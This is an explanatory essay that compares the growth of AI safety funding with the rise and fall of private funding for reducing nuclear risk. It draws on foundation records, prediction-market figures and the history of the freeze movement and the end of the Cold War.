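# Will AI safety funding fade as nuclear risk funding did?

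## The question and the kinds of money it concerns

Nuclear risk funding is money spent to make nuclear war, accidents, theft or proliferation (the spread of the weapons to new countries or groups) less likely. AI safety funding is what foundations, donors, governments and AI companies spend to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Private funding for nuclear risk grew in the 1970s and 1980s and shrank after the Cold War, which is the reason to ask whether AI safety funding will fade too. AI safety funding is still growing. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running digest from a platform for charitable grants, shows an expected rise from 2025 to 2026 for every funder with a figure in both years.

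The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union from soon after 1945 until the Soviet collapse of 1991. Each side came to hold enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other even after absorbing a first attack, and relied on that threat, known as deterrence, to keep the other from starting a war. World stockpiles have fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 now, according to *Nuclear weapons*, a profile by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours. The two governments also negotiated arms control agreements, which cap, cut or ban kinds of weapons. Private donors contributed by funding policy research, public campaigns, and meetings between American and Soviet scientists. When the Soviet Union broke up, its weapons and the material for making more were spread across Russia, Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan. The United States began a programme to dismantle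 and secure them, called Cooperative Threat Reduction, or Nunn-Lugar after its two sponsors in the Senate. Public fear of nuclear war declined in the years that followed.

### A question that someone could score

"Will AI safety funding fade?" is too vague to have a right or wrong answer. A more precise question is whether AI safety funding will be well below its peak some years later, as private nuclear risk funding was in the 1990s. That still leaves open whose funding, which peak, how many years and how far below.

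Measuring from the peak causes the most trouble, because every other year is lower and the comparison will always show a fall. Manifold's *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on a prediction-market site, lists $83.7 million of private nuclear funding for 2018 and $27.2 million for 2021, a drop of two thirds in three years. Measured from 2016, when the figure was $45.9 million, the drop is two fifths. Averaging three years at a time removes some of this noise.

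One usable test might be whether the three-year average of private AI safety giving, after inflation, is less than half its peak ten years after reaching it. The one-half threshold and the ten-year period are conventions, and others would be reasonable, but the choice matters. The MacArthur Foundation, for decades one of the main nuclear funders, supplied about 32 percent of private nuclear money before it left the field. Its departure alone would not count as fading if the test required a decline of one half, and would narrowly miss if the test required a decline of one third.

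The peak in AI safety funding also can't be dated yet, so a question opened today would need a fixed base year. It could ask, for example, whether private giving in 2035 to 2037 will average less than half its 2026 level. That question has a definite closing date but would miss a later boom and bust. If funding tripled by 2030 and then fell back to its current level, it would not count as having faded.

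Forecasters have already tried smaller versions of this question. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *How much philanthropic funding will go to nuclear issues in 2025?* (2022) had a median forecast of $17.6 million, with the middle half of the probability between $7.1 million and $39 million. Only six people took part, so the forecast is weak evidence. *What will be the total size of Open Philanthropy's 2022 grants* (havlickova.blanka, 2021), also on Metaculus, asked about the nuclear grants of a single foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving. The community forecast was $1.83 million, and the answer was about $505,000. Small sums are easy to miss by a large ratio, but if forecasters can miss one funder's total for one year by a factor of more than three, a ten-year forecast for a whole field should have wide margins.

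Scoring also needs a data source that both sides accept beforehand. Manifold named one for nuclear funding, a grant database called the Peace and Security Funding Map. The closest equivalent for AI safety is Manifund's bulletin, but Manifund warns that its numbers are often best guesses and that some money appears twice, when one funder gives to another. The billion dollars Manifund lists for Coefficient Giving in 2026 also appears to be that funder's allocation to catastrophic risks in general, not just AI. A grant to study AI in nuclear command systems could count as either AI safety or nuclear funding.

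### Forecasting from similar cases

A forecaster taking the inside view starts from the particulars, such as who the donors are, how rich they are, and what the technology is doing. To take the outside view, the forecaster first sets those particulars aside and looks at how similar cases turned out. A family planning a new kitchen takes the inside view when it adds up the builder's schedule week by week, and the outside view when it asks how long the neighbours' kitchens took. The neighbours' kitchens are often the better guide, because the schedule leaves out whatever nobody thought of. They are the reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to help predict how it will turn out. The base rate is the share of them that ran over by a month or more.

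Nuclear risk funding is one case in a possible reference class for AI safety funding. Choosing the other fields to include takes judgment, and the choice affects the answer, because causes that depend on a few rich donors may well have faded at a different rate from causes that guard against a dangerous technology. Ruhl (2023), in *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for donors from the charity Founders Pledge, points out that reference classes and base rates for nuclear war itself are scarce, so a wide range of opinions about it remains plausible. Funding is easier to study because grants leave records and funding for many causes has risen and declined, but estimating a base rate requires more cases than nuclear risk alone.

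### Dollars, shares and people

Money for a cause can be said to fade when there is a lasting fall in real spending (spending after inflation), in the cause's share of all giving, or in the number of people working on it. These often move together, but they don't have to. For example, a hypothetical field might spend $100 million and employ 500 people in its best year, and ten years later one of two things might have happened.

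| | Peak year | Ten years on, after a boom in giving | Ten years on, after a slump in giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The field's spending, in peak-year dollars | $100 million | $100 million | $70 million |
| All charitable giving, in peak-year dollars | $20 billion | $40 billion | $12 billion |
| The field's share of giving | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.58% |
| People at work in the field | 500 | 400 | 500 |

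After the boom, the field's income might have risen from $100 million to $130 million, but if prices have also risen by 30 percent, its real income is unchanged. Its share of giving has halved because the new fortunes went elsewhere, and it has lost a fifth of its people because each one now costs $250,000 in peak-year dollars, up from $200,000. After the slump, real spending is down by 30 percent, but the field's share of giving has risen because other causes lost more, and its headcount is unchanged because it replaced senior staff with cheaper junior ones.

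Real spending measures what a field can buy. The share is the best sign of whether donors still rank the cause as highly as they did, which matters if funding faded because people stopped worrying. Headcount comes closest to measuring the field's capacity, but it is the hardest to establish. 80,000 Hours counts about 70 staff at three of the largest nongovernmental organisations working on nuclear risk. It also divides its guess at relevant government spending by a salary of $50,000 to get around 20,000 people for the whole area. Both counts may be fair, so a forecast about "people at work" needs to specify which one it uses. The scored question above uses real spending because grant records, though flawed, are better than staff records.

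### Private, government, company and weapons money

Private giving comes from foundations and individual donors. Open Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy*, an older review of the field, found that private giving on nuclear issues went mostly to policy research in the United States and to graduate training. Some also went to advocacy and to "track II" diplomacy, in which analysts and current or former officials from different countries meet outside formal negotiations. These activities are cheap by the standards of national security.

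Government risk reduction pays for the hardware and inspectors needed to secure bomb material, detect tests and verify that civilian nuclear plants stay civilian. The sums are far larger, and they sit inside budgets that mostly serve another purpose. According to 80,000 Hours, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency that looks after the country's warheads, has a budget of around $25 billion, including $19.8 billion for modernising weapons and around $2.5 billion for nonproliferation, emergency response and counterterrorism. Only about a tenth of the agency's budget is clearly for risk reduction.

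Nuclear risk funding here excludes the $19.8 billion spent on weapons. If it included the arsenal, it would grow with every arms race, and asking whether it had faded would be useless. Someone who thinks that deterrence has prevented a third world war will object that the arsenal is the biggest risk-reduction programme of all. That is a serious position, and 80,000 Hours itself says only that the effect of modernisation on risk is unclear. The matching exclusion for AI is money spent on making models more capable.

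AI companies employ their own safety researchers, but company spending has hardly any counterpart in nuclear risk, where 80,000 Hours does not consider the private sector a major source of money. Company spending on AI safety is hard to count because each company decides which work to call safety, and research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. The kinds of money also mix. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a pooled research fund of more than £27 million called the Alignment Project. According to Manifund, its backers include the charity Schmidt Sciences as well as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, so listing the full sum under government, charity and company funding would count it three times.

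### Why the total misleads

Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, used the records of a network of grantmakers in peace and security to put private nuclear giving at about $47 million a year. An older 80,000 Hours profile, *Nuclear war*, put all spending on nuclear risk, including by governments, at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, after a discount for money that does less to prevent the worst outcomes. If the ends of that range are the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the median is the square root of 1 × 10, or about $3.2 billion, and the mean, which the long upper tail pulls up, is about $4 billion. Private giving is 1.2 percent of that mean, so by this estimate total spending would fall by about 1 percent if every private donor left.

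The arithmetic is right, but the result depends almost entirely on the denominator. In its current profile, 80,000 Hours guesses that governments spend something like $10 billion on reducing nuclear risk, worth perhaps $1 billion after adjusting for quality, and says it is extremely uncertain about both figures. The private $47 million is 0.5 percent of the first and 4.7 percent of the second. The same is true of MacArthur's departure. Its roughly $15 million a year was about a third of private giving but less than half a percent of the assumed $4 billion, so someone who followed only the total would have missed an event that people in the field talked about for years.

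Private money pays for analysis independent of government, which governments mostly do not fund. Toma argues that governments pursue narrow national interests and need an outside check, and that private money also pays for public education and for risks that officials will not take. James Scouras, a former chief scientist of a Pentagon office for advanced systems and concepts, makes a similar case in his review of Ruhl's guide. He wants donors to challenge "unimaginative, even wrongheaded and dangerous, government policies". Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, went further in Arms Control Wonk's *The Gift of Giving* (2012). He wrote that officials are too busy to act as their own think tanks, and that he found it hard to name a big success in arms control that had not started with outsiders living on grants.

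The favourite example is Cooperative Threat Reduction. Benedict (2004), who then ran MacArthur's peace and security programme, credited researchers on private grants with working out the idea and monitoring the programme afterwards. By her account, about $2 million of philanthropy helped bring about nearly $8 billion of government spending, or almost 4,000 public dollars for each private one. That spending had by then paid for dismantling more than 6,000 warheads.

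The ratio is not a reliable measure of the return on private funding. Benedict was describing her own foundation's success, and Krepon opened his essay by warning readers about his conflicts of interest. Congress would have had to deal with loose warheads after the Soviet collapse with or without a grant, and Benedict herself says that the senators rightly take credit for the law. She estimates that private funding for the whole field was about $40 million a year around 2000, so the $2 million was about a twentieth of one year's giving at that level. A fair rate of return would have to include the money given in every year, including the grants that led nowhere.

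A narrower claim is sound. Governments do pay for some outside research, but they have little reason to fund work that concludes their own policy is dangerous, so when private donors leave, nobody else is likely to fund that work. AI companies likewise have little reason to fund research critical of their products. A large rise in their safety budgets could hide a collapse in outside scrutiny, just as $4 billion of government spending can hide the loss of $47 million.

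## How private money for reducing nuclear risk rose and fell

Partial counts by different people, some covering one foundation and some a whole field, show that private funding for reducing nuclear risk rose in the 1970s and 1980s, fell in the 1990s, partly recovered after 2001, peaked in 2018 and then fell steeply again. Nobody kept one continuous account over the whole period. This section also gives the main sums in 2024 dollars, using the US consumer price index. By that measure, one dollar in 1973 bought about as much as seven dollars in 2024.

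### Ford, Carnegie and MacArthur

In March 1973 the board of the Ford Foundation set aside $4.5 million, or about $32 million in 2024 dollars, for research and teaching on international security and arms control. Ford's president, McGeorge Bundy, had been national security adviser to President Kennedy. He and the Harvard chemist Paul Doty feared that the first generation of arms control experts would leave no successors. Harvard received $3 million, which paid for a new centre that had 21 research fellows by its second year. Cornell received $400,000 for five years. If Ford spent the whole sum over five years, it spent roughly $5 million a year in 2024 dollars.

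Larger sums arrived in the 1980s. Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, says its nuclear security programme began in 1983. Its *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced* (2025) puts the programme's total funding since then at more than $160 million, not adjusted for inflation, or a little under $4 million a year on average.

The MacArthur Foundation began a programme on peace and international cooperation in 1984. Its first director, Ruth Adams, had edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In seven years she helped distribute $133 million among 655 recipients, including Harvard, Cornell and Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers. That averaged $19 million a year, or about $52 million in 2024 dollars, around ten times Ford's yearly rate a decade earlier. Adams also encouraged anthropologists, sociologists and literary scholars to work on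 security, so some of this money falls outside a strict definition of nuclear risk funding.

Some recipients came to depend on this kind of money. John Cavanagh, who runs the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank in Washington, told The Nation for its article *You Never Give Me Your Money* that in the early 1980s more than half of the institute's funding was for work on foreign and military policy. By the time of the article, less than a tenth of what the institute raised each year came from funders interested in peace and security.

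The number of donors was already falling while MacArthur was giving at its early rate. Mitchel Wallerstein, a MacArthur vice-president, counted 75 foundations making grants in international security in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994 (Persbo and Seyle, *Reclaiming Relevance*, 2025). The number was down by more than a quarter before the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. MacArthur's arrival may have hidden this at the time, because one very large new donor can more than replace the money lost from 20 small ones.

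### The fall of the 1990s

Mary Lord, a long-time analyst of international grantmaking, surveyed foundations with programmes in peace, security and international relations. She found that giving for those subjects fell after the end of the Cold War, when many donors thought the danger had passed. Pasic's *Foundations In Security*, a review of grantmaking for the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, reports that foundation giving as a whole rose over roughly the same years, so the field's share of all giving must have fallen by a larger percentage than its dollars did.

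Lord's survey is better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size. Her category, "Peace, Security and International Affairs", covers much more than nuclear risk, and foundations were changing what they meant by security at the time. Pasic noted that environmental stewardship, human rights, economic development and civil society could all now count as contributions to security. He found it hard to say whether new money for such work had made up for the money lost to the older kind of security work.

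The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Giving Abroad* reports, for example, that the Pew Charitable Trusts' international giving rose from $18.3 million in 1990 to $36.2 million in 1994, mainly because Pew wanted to promote democracy and civil society in Eastern Europe. Pew's international giving then fell to $13.2 million by 1996. If the Eastern European work counts as security spending, the fall in funding is milder in the early 1990s, and comes later, than if only arms control counts.

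Some of the old donors stayed. Benedict recalled that Ford increased its funding for grassroots advocacy and policy analysis in the mid-1990s, while the field lost about $1 million a year from the Rockefeller Foundation. She estimated that the whole field received $40 million a year around 2000, or about $73 million in 2024 dollars. MacArthur's early programme alone had given about $52 million a year in 2024 dollars. If the other donors of the 1980s together gave more than about $21 million a year, the field was larger then than in 2000. That seems likely, because Ford, Carnegie and dozens of smaller foundations were all giving.

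### The Nuclear Threat Initiative and a partial revival

In 2001 Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, and Sam Nunn, one of the two senators behind Cooperative Threat Reduction, started a charity called the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Benedict put its initial funding at about $50 million a year ($89 million in 2024 dollars), more than her estimate for the entire field a year earlier. By 2003 its funding had fallen to about $25 million ($43 million in 2024 dollars).

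The Initiative spent much of this money on physical work that governments usually pay for. The Foreign Service Journal (2007) describes a US effort to remove highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a bomb, from a reactor site in Serbia. The effort stalled because officials lacked legal authority for some of the expenses, and the Initiative paid $5 million so that it could proceed. In 2006 the Initiative offered $50 million, or about $78 million in 2024 dollars, to start an international bank of reactor fuel for countries to draw on.

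Benedict wrote that established US policy organisations, including think tanks and advocacy groups, received fewer grants from the new money than expected. The W. Alton Jones Foundation, which had supplied more than a quarter of her $40 million, had left the field in 2000. Share prices then fell, and the remaining foundations could not raise their budgets to fill the gap. A charity that secured uranium could therefore have had its best year in 2002 while a group that lobbied for treaties was laying off staff.

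The attacks of 11 September 2001 revived some interest, though part of that interest was in terrorism. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Arms and the Foundation* notes that MacArthur dedicated $5 million to "long-term responses to terrorist attacks". A former MacArthur grantmaker wrote in American Diplomacy's *Foundations Can Play a Role in International Peace and Security* (2010) that he had helped make $50 million in grants on nuclear, biological and space weapons from 2002 to 2006. That is about $10 million a year, or some $17 million in 2024 dollars.

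The Peace and Security Funders Group, which later built the Peace and Security Funding Map, published a fuller count in *Peace and Security Grantmaking by U.S. Foundations, 2008–2009* (2010), covering more than 2,000 grants by 91 foundations. Grants for controlling and eliminating weapons, mainly nuclear ones, came to $40.1 million in 2008 and $35.5 million in 2009. The Hewlett Foundation had just launched a nuclear security initiative, and the group thought that hopes for the new US administration might have raised funding slightly. But Ford announced in 2009 that it would close its international security programme.

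Foundation giving on nuclear risk had probably not returned to its 2000 level by 2008. Benedict's total for 2000, which covers "peace and security organizations", is $40 million, or $73 million in 2024 dollars. All the grants in the association's database came to $136 million in 2008, nearly three times her total after inflation. Grants on weapons alone came to $58 million in 2024 dollars, about a fifth less than her total. The weapons figure is probably the better comparison, because her essay is mostly about arms control and weapons of mass destruction, while the database also covers work such as preventing civil wars. If so, the revival came mainly from the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

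### The peak of 2018 and the years since

Manifold's question lists yearly totals of private giving to reduce nuclear risk from 2016 to 2021. Adjusted for inflation, the total rose by about three quarters from 2016 to 2018, then fell by 70 percent over the next three years.

The question's writer presumably took these totals from the Peace and Security Funding Map but gave no search settings. According to Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group's *Peace and Security Funding Index*, the Map supplies data in real time and includes grants by the US government. A later search could therefore return a different total, and a search that includes government grants would mix public money with private. Toma's report links to searches of the Map both with and without those grants. The question describes its figures as philanthropic, so the writer probably left government money out, but nothing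 on the page confirms it.

Late reporting could also make funding in the last year or two look lower than it was. Manifold's question dates from about 2022, when some foundations may not yet have reported their 2021 grants. The association's 2009 figures were still missing data from several foundations a year later, and it estimated the gap at $2 million to $3 million in a total of $121 million. A gap of about 2 percent could not explain a fall of two thirds.

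| Year | What the figure covers | Dollars of the time | 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Ford's appropriation, for several years | $4.5 million | $32 million |
| 1984 to about 1990 | MacArthur's peace programme, yearly average | $19 million | $52 million |
| About 2000 | Peace and security field, Benedict's estimate | $40 million | $73 million |
| 2001 | Nuclear Threat Initiative alone | $50 million | $89 million |
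| 2003 | Nuclear Threat Initiative alone | $25 million | $43 million |
| 2008 | Foundation grants on weapons, mainly nuclear | $40.1 million | $58 million |
| 2009 | Foundation grants on weapons, mainly nuclear | $35.5 million | $52 million |
| 2016 | Private nuclear giving, as listed by Manifold | $45.9 million | $60 million |
| 2017 | Same | $72.9 million | $93 million |
| 2018 | Same | $83.7 million | $105 million |
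| 2019 | Same | $49.8 million | $61 million |
| 2020 | Same | $33.5 million | $41 million |
| 2021 | Same | $27.2 million | $31 million |

Manifold's list stops at 2021, and the evidence for later years comes from individual funders' announcements. The MacArthur Foundation made its last nuclear grants in 2022, according to its *Nuclear Challenges*. In May 2025 Persbo and Seyle described a funding crisis in arms control and disarmament. Both work for PAX sapiens, a peacebuilding organisation that raises and gives money in the field, so they had an interest in warning of a crisis.

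A month earlier, PAX sapiens had joined Carnegie, Founders Pledge, the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy and an anonymous donor in a consortium with up to $10.2 million to give over two years. That is about $5 million a year, less than a fifth of the 2021 total, and some of it may be money the members would have given anyway.

Demand for this money far exceeded supply. Carnegie Corporation of New York (2026) announced that the consortium's first round drew nearly 500 applications and paid $5.44 million to 12 projects. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the value of the promising proposals at more than $68 million, so the consortium funded about 8% of that amount. The round is a better measure of how many groups sought money than of how much the field received, since Carnegie and others also make grants outside the consortium. The consortium held a second call in May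 2026.

### Why the counts disagree

Some of the rise and fall in recorded funding comes from how grants are counted. If a foundation promises a think tank $9 million over three years, the think tank may spend $3 million a year, but a database that records grants on approval will show $9 million in the first year and nothing in the next two. The Peace and Security Funders Group counted grants this way. Between 2008 and 2009, MacArthur's weapons grants dropped from $11.5 million to $4.4 million, and the group attributed much of the decline in its overall total to large multi-year commitments that MacArthur had made in 2008. Total weapons grants fell by 11 percent that year, but without MacArthur they rose by 9 percent.

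The same bookkeeping can delay the visible effect of a donor's departure. Ford made substantial closing grants in 2009, so its exit would first show up in the 2010 totals. Endowments also distort the record. In 1978 Ford gave Cornell $500,000 towards a permanent fund for its peace studies programme. A grant database would count that gift once, although the fund was meant to pay out every year.

A few large multi-year grants in 2017 and 2018 could have produced part of the 2018 peak and part of the drop after it. In 2024 dollars, funding averaged $86 million a year from 2016 to 2018 and $44 million a year from 2019 to 2021. This 48 percent fall is smaller than the 70 percent fall between 2018 and 2021, but still large. Some grants from the peak years may have paid salaries until 2021, in which case the recipients' income fell more slowly than either figure implies.

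Averages can also hide a fall. Toma expected her total of $47 million a year to drop to about $42 million once MacArthur had left and Longview had come in. She wrote that in June 2022, but Manifold's total for 2021 was already well below that, at $27.2 million. Her MacArthur average covers 2014 to 2020. If her total covers the same seven years, it fits Manifold's figures only if giving averaged about $22 million a year in 2014 and 2015. Either giving was very low in those two years or the two sets of figures come from different searches.

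Funding totals depend more on what counts as security than on bookkeeping. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Making Philanthropy Safe for the World* lists $27.5 million for MacArthur's global security programme in 1997, $13.2 million for Carnegie's security consortium in the same year, and $13.9 million for W. Alton Jones's programme in 1998. Together they come to $54.6 million, well above the $40 million Benedict estimated for the entire field two or three years later.

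Both sides had reasons to favour their own figures. The article's author, Devon Gaffney Cross, was a foundation executive who wanted donors to back a stronger American defence, and large sums helped her case that disarmament groups dominated the debate. Benedict was arguing that money was short. Both accounts can still be right, because MacArthur's programme had by then widened to include sustainability, migration and refugees. Less of W. Alton Jones's money went to other subjects, and Benedict's $10 million to $12 million for that foundation is not far from the article's $13.9 million.

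Counts of donors vary even more than dollar totals. The sociologist Sada Aksartova studied 212 foundations that gave to peace-related causes between 1988 and 1996, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review (2003). Wallerstein's count for 1994, within that period, was 25. Aksartova's sample included foundations that made only one grant in the nine years, and "peace" covers more than international security. In 2008 and 2009, 43 foundations made at least one grant on weapons, but only 11 gave more than $1 million over the two years, and one gave $1,000. So 43 donors in 2008 and 2009 do not amount to a recovery from 25 in 1994.

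Many counts also leave out gifts from rich individuals. The association's totals exclude gifts from individuals and spending by charities that run their own projects. The Nuclear Threat Initiative was mostly a charity of that kind and relied largely on Turner and the investor Warren Buffett, so it appears in the data only as a recipient, with $6.5 million from three grants. An older Open Philanthropy review likewise put foundation giving on nuclear weapons at about $30 million a year and listed the Initiative's budget of $17 million to $18 million separately.

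The yearly series that begins in 2016 peaks in 2018, but total private funding may have been higher in 2001. Taking W. Alton Jones's share out of Benedict's $40 million and adding the Initiative's $50 million gives roughly $79 million for 2001, or about $140 million in 2024 dollars, a third more than the 2018 total. The sum is rough because the $50 million is what donors had provided, and the Initiative may have spent it later.

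### The shape of the series

Private funding for reducing nuclear risk rose and fell rather than fading steadily. It fell in the 1990s, but by 2001 a few very rich donors had more than made up the loss in dollars, though they paid for different work. Funding was lower again by 2009, roughly doubled by 2018 if the two data series are comparable, and had fallen below its 2009 level by 2020. A forecaster would therefore have seen a fading field in 1999 but a recovering one in 2018.

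The field's share of peace and security giving declined more steadily. Weapons grants made up 29 percent of the association's total in both 2008 and 2009, and the association wrote that nuclear work had already lost much ground to other issues since the Cold War. By 2019 peace and security grants had reached roughly $435 million, according to Inside Philanthropy, and Manifold's $49.8 million for nuclear work was about 11 percent of that.

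Part of this drop comes from later surveys covering more foundations. The Foundation Center and the Peace and Security Funders Group's *Peace and Security Funding Index* (2016) counted 288 foundations for 2013, three times as many as the 2008 survey, and many of the additions probably gave nothing to nuclear work. Still, the $49.8 million given to nuclear work in 2019 was worth about the same after inflation as the $40.1 million given in 2008. Over those eleven years, foundations gave much more to other peace and security work but almost no new money to reducing nuclear risk.

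## Treaties, the end of the Cold War and the sense that the danger had passed

Most accounts attribute the fall in nuclear risk funding to the end of the Cold War. David Callahan wrote in The Nation in 2018 that funders moved on to other issues when the threat seemed to recede. If that is right, good news about AI risk could threaten AI safety funding as much as a recession could. But "the end of the Cold War" refers to several events spread over nine years: two new treaties, the renewal of a third, a test ban and the collapse of the Soviet Union. The movement against nuclear weapons had begun to shrink before any of them.

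### From a signing ceremony to a foundation's budget

The sociologist David Meyer, in *How to Save the World*, argues that people stop protesting when governments appear able to manage a danger, even if they have not removed it. Movements grow around simple demands, and a treaty, or even the start of talks, makes those demands less urgent. Meyer notes that leaders have used arms control to deal with opposition at home as well as the arms race. After the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, the number of tests went up, but they took place underground and produced little fallout to worry the public.

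Movements then lose members. David Cortright, who led SANE/FREEZE, at one time the largest peace group in the United States, told Catherine Cevoli for ZNetwork that the "very success" of social movements leads people to forget them and go back to their normal lives. He said that handing out leaflets on street corners at weekends isn't normal, and that people had done it because they were scared.

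Foundations then lose one of their signs that the issue matters. Callahan describes philanthropy as a follower of social movements, with grants often starting only once dissent is rising. A board also has little to look at when its nuclear programme goes well because, as Krepon writes in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, success in this field consists largely of what doesn't happen, such as nuclear tests, mushroom clouds and stolen warheads. Most of the evidence for this step comes from people like Krepon, whose think tank relied on funding from MacArthur and Carnegie and who had an incentive to think that departing boards were wrong.

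A movement can also decline while its supporters are still afraid. In the late 1940s people still feared nuclear weapons, according to Waging Nonviolence (2017), but growing hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union left them little hope of getting rid of the bomb. Meyer attributes the same decline to people in the West coming to fear the Soviet Union more than they feared nuclear war. AI safety donors might likewise stop giving while they are as afraid of AI as ever, if they decide that nobody can slow a race with China or that losing the race would be worse than running it.

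### The freeze movement shrank first

The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to agree to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, launched it around 1980. The historian Lawrence Wittner writes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that the campaign won over nearly all peace groups, many religious, professional and labour organisations, and the Democratic Party, which put the freeze in a presidential platform.

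Colwell and Bond (1994), in *American Peace Movement Organizations*, followed peace groups through the end of the Cold War. They drew their sample from a national directory that listed 8,800 peace groups in 1986 and 7,700 in 1987. In 1988, 411 groups answered their questionnaire, about two thirds of which had reported budgets of $30,000 or more. By 1992, 57 of the 411 had closed or stopped working on peace, and another 33 had no working telephone number or postal address.

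Large national groups lost members too. Physicians for Social Responsibility, a group of anti-nuclear doctors, went from 55,000 members in the mid-1980s to 40,000 in 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Grow Complacent* (1990). SANE/FREEZE, formed in 1987 when the two largest peace organisations merged, started with 170,000 members, according to the encyclopedia entry *National Committee For a Sane Nuclear Policy*. It became Peace Action in 1993, and a later article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists puts its membership at 100,000.

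| Measure | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace groups in the national directory | 8,800 (1986) | 7,700 (1987) | −12.5% |
| Surveyed groups still working | 411 (1988) | 321 (1992) | −22% |
| Median membership, larger groups | 1,500 (1988) | 1,000 (1992) | −33% |
| Median membership, smaller groups | 63 (1988) | 45 (1992) | −29% |
| Physicians for Social Responsibility | 55,000 (mid-1980s) | 40,000 (1990) | −27% |
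| SANE/FREEZE, later Peace Action | 170,000 (1987) | 100,000 (after 1993) | −41% |

The directory lost an eighth of its groups in a single year, before the first of the big treaties. Among the surveyed groups, about 6 percent closed each year from 1988 to 1992. Any new groups that joined the directory would have offset some of its losses, so old groups were probably disappearing faster before the Berlin Wall fell than after it. That comparison is weakened by possible changes in the directory's coverage, which relied on paid informants reporting the groups they knew, and by the survey's leaning towards larger groups, which tend to last longer.

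The larger groups lost a third of their median membership between 1988 and 1992 but kept their real budgets. Their median spending rose from $85,000 to $110,700, though Colwell and Bond calculate that inflation took nearly all of that gain. The smaller groups' median spending fell from $6,250 to $2,800. Foundation grants may explain part of the difference, because 64 percent of the larger groups received some in 1992, compared with 16 percent of the smaller ones. The 1992 medians leave out groups that had closed, so both larger and smaller groups fared worse than these figures suggest.

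It is harder to tell whether press coverage fell along with membership. Colwell and Bond asked the groups about coverage only in 1992, when almost 70 percent said a newspaper had written about them in the past year, and there is no earlier figure for comparison.

Forsberg blamed the freeze movement's decline on both failure and success. The House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution, but Congress kept approving new weapons, and she thought the Democrats had adopted the slogan without the policy. Reagan's second term brought slow progress in arms control, the reforms of the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev and quarrels among peace groups. "That combination did us in," she told Cevoli. Polls had shown between 75 and 85 percent of the public on the movement's side, yet voters re-elected Reagan in a landslide. Daniel Ellsberg concluded that the arms race was a low priority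 for most people who opposed it.

### Separating the treaties from the Soviet collapse

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including those whose arrival in Europe had drawn huge protests. Peace Action credits the freeze movement with the treaty, but NuclearBan.US points out that most of the visible protest had died down long before.

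The signing therefore can't have started the decline, but the change of tone that led up to it may have. According to Peace Action, Reagan began saying in April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Public fear of nuclear weapons fell and, by Meyer's account, the movement declined as Reagan's rhetoric softened, even though military spending was rising and NATO was placing new missiles in Europe.

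START I, the first treaty to cut the two countries' long-range weapons, took much longer. The talks opened in 1982, according to the Arms Control Association's *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat*, and the two presidents signed the treaty in July 1991. The Soviet Union dissolved five months later, so yearly figures can't separate the effect of the treaty from that of the collapse. The doctors' group had already lost more than a quarter of its members by October 1990, before either event. Colwell and Bond also asked about recent crises and found that the Gulf War of 1991 had changed the groups' activities more than events in the Soviet bloc had.

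In 1995, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty's first 25-year term ended, its members extended it indefinitely. Most countries have promised under the treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. Benedict counts the extension as a success that groups funded partly by private grants helped achieve. It also meant that campaigners could no longer raise money by warning that the treaty was about to lapse. The public was already hard to reach. William Sloane Coffin, a minister and former president of SANE/FREEZE, joined a three-week fast to draw attention to the renewal, and he described the country to Cevoli as "slothful right now".

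The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions but has never come into force. The United States had already stopped testing voluntarily, which Benedict also lists as a success. That may have made ratification look less pressing to donors who might otherwise have stayed because the treaty was unfinished. People who describe donors leaving in the 1990s cite the end of the Cold War, not the agreements of 1995 and 1996, which probably did little to lower a fear that had already faded.

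The 1963 test ban comes closest to showing the effect of a treaty without a Soviet collapse. Physicians for Social Responsibility, founded two years earlier, lost members after the ban and did not recover until the late 1970s. According to EBSCO, the treaty also sped up SANE's loss of members. SANE was a committee against testing that later merged into SANE/FREEZE. Other causes complicate both cases. A senator's charge that communists had infiltrated SANE had already hurt the group, and the International Disarmament Institute's *Nuclear Freeze Campaign, 1970s-1980s* lists the shift to protesting the Vietnam War from 1965 as a second cause.

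So a treaty, or the prospect of one, seems enough to shrink a movement's membership. The Soviet collapse probably affected donors more than the treaties did. By Mitchel Wallerstein's counts, the number of foundations making grants in international security fell by 7 to 8 percent a year from 1984 to 1988, and by about 12 percent a year from 1988 to 1994. Donors were already leaving while Reagan and Gorbachev were negotiating, and the end of the rivalry made them leave faster.

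### Old programmes under wider names

Few foundations announced that they were ending their work on nuclear weapons. More often they changed the purpose of their programmes. Ford turned mainly to domestic work on social justice and education, and its support for university research on security shrank. This is consistent with Benedict's recollection that Ford gave more to peace advocacy in the mid-1990s, because that money went to campaign groups rather than university centres.

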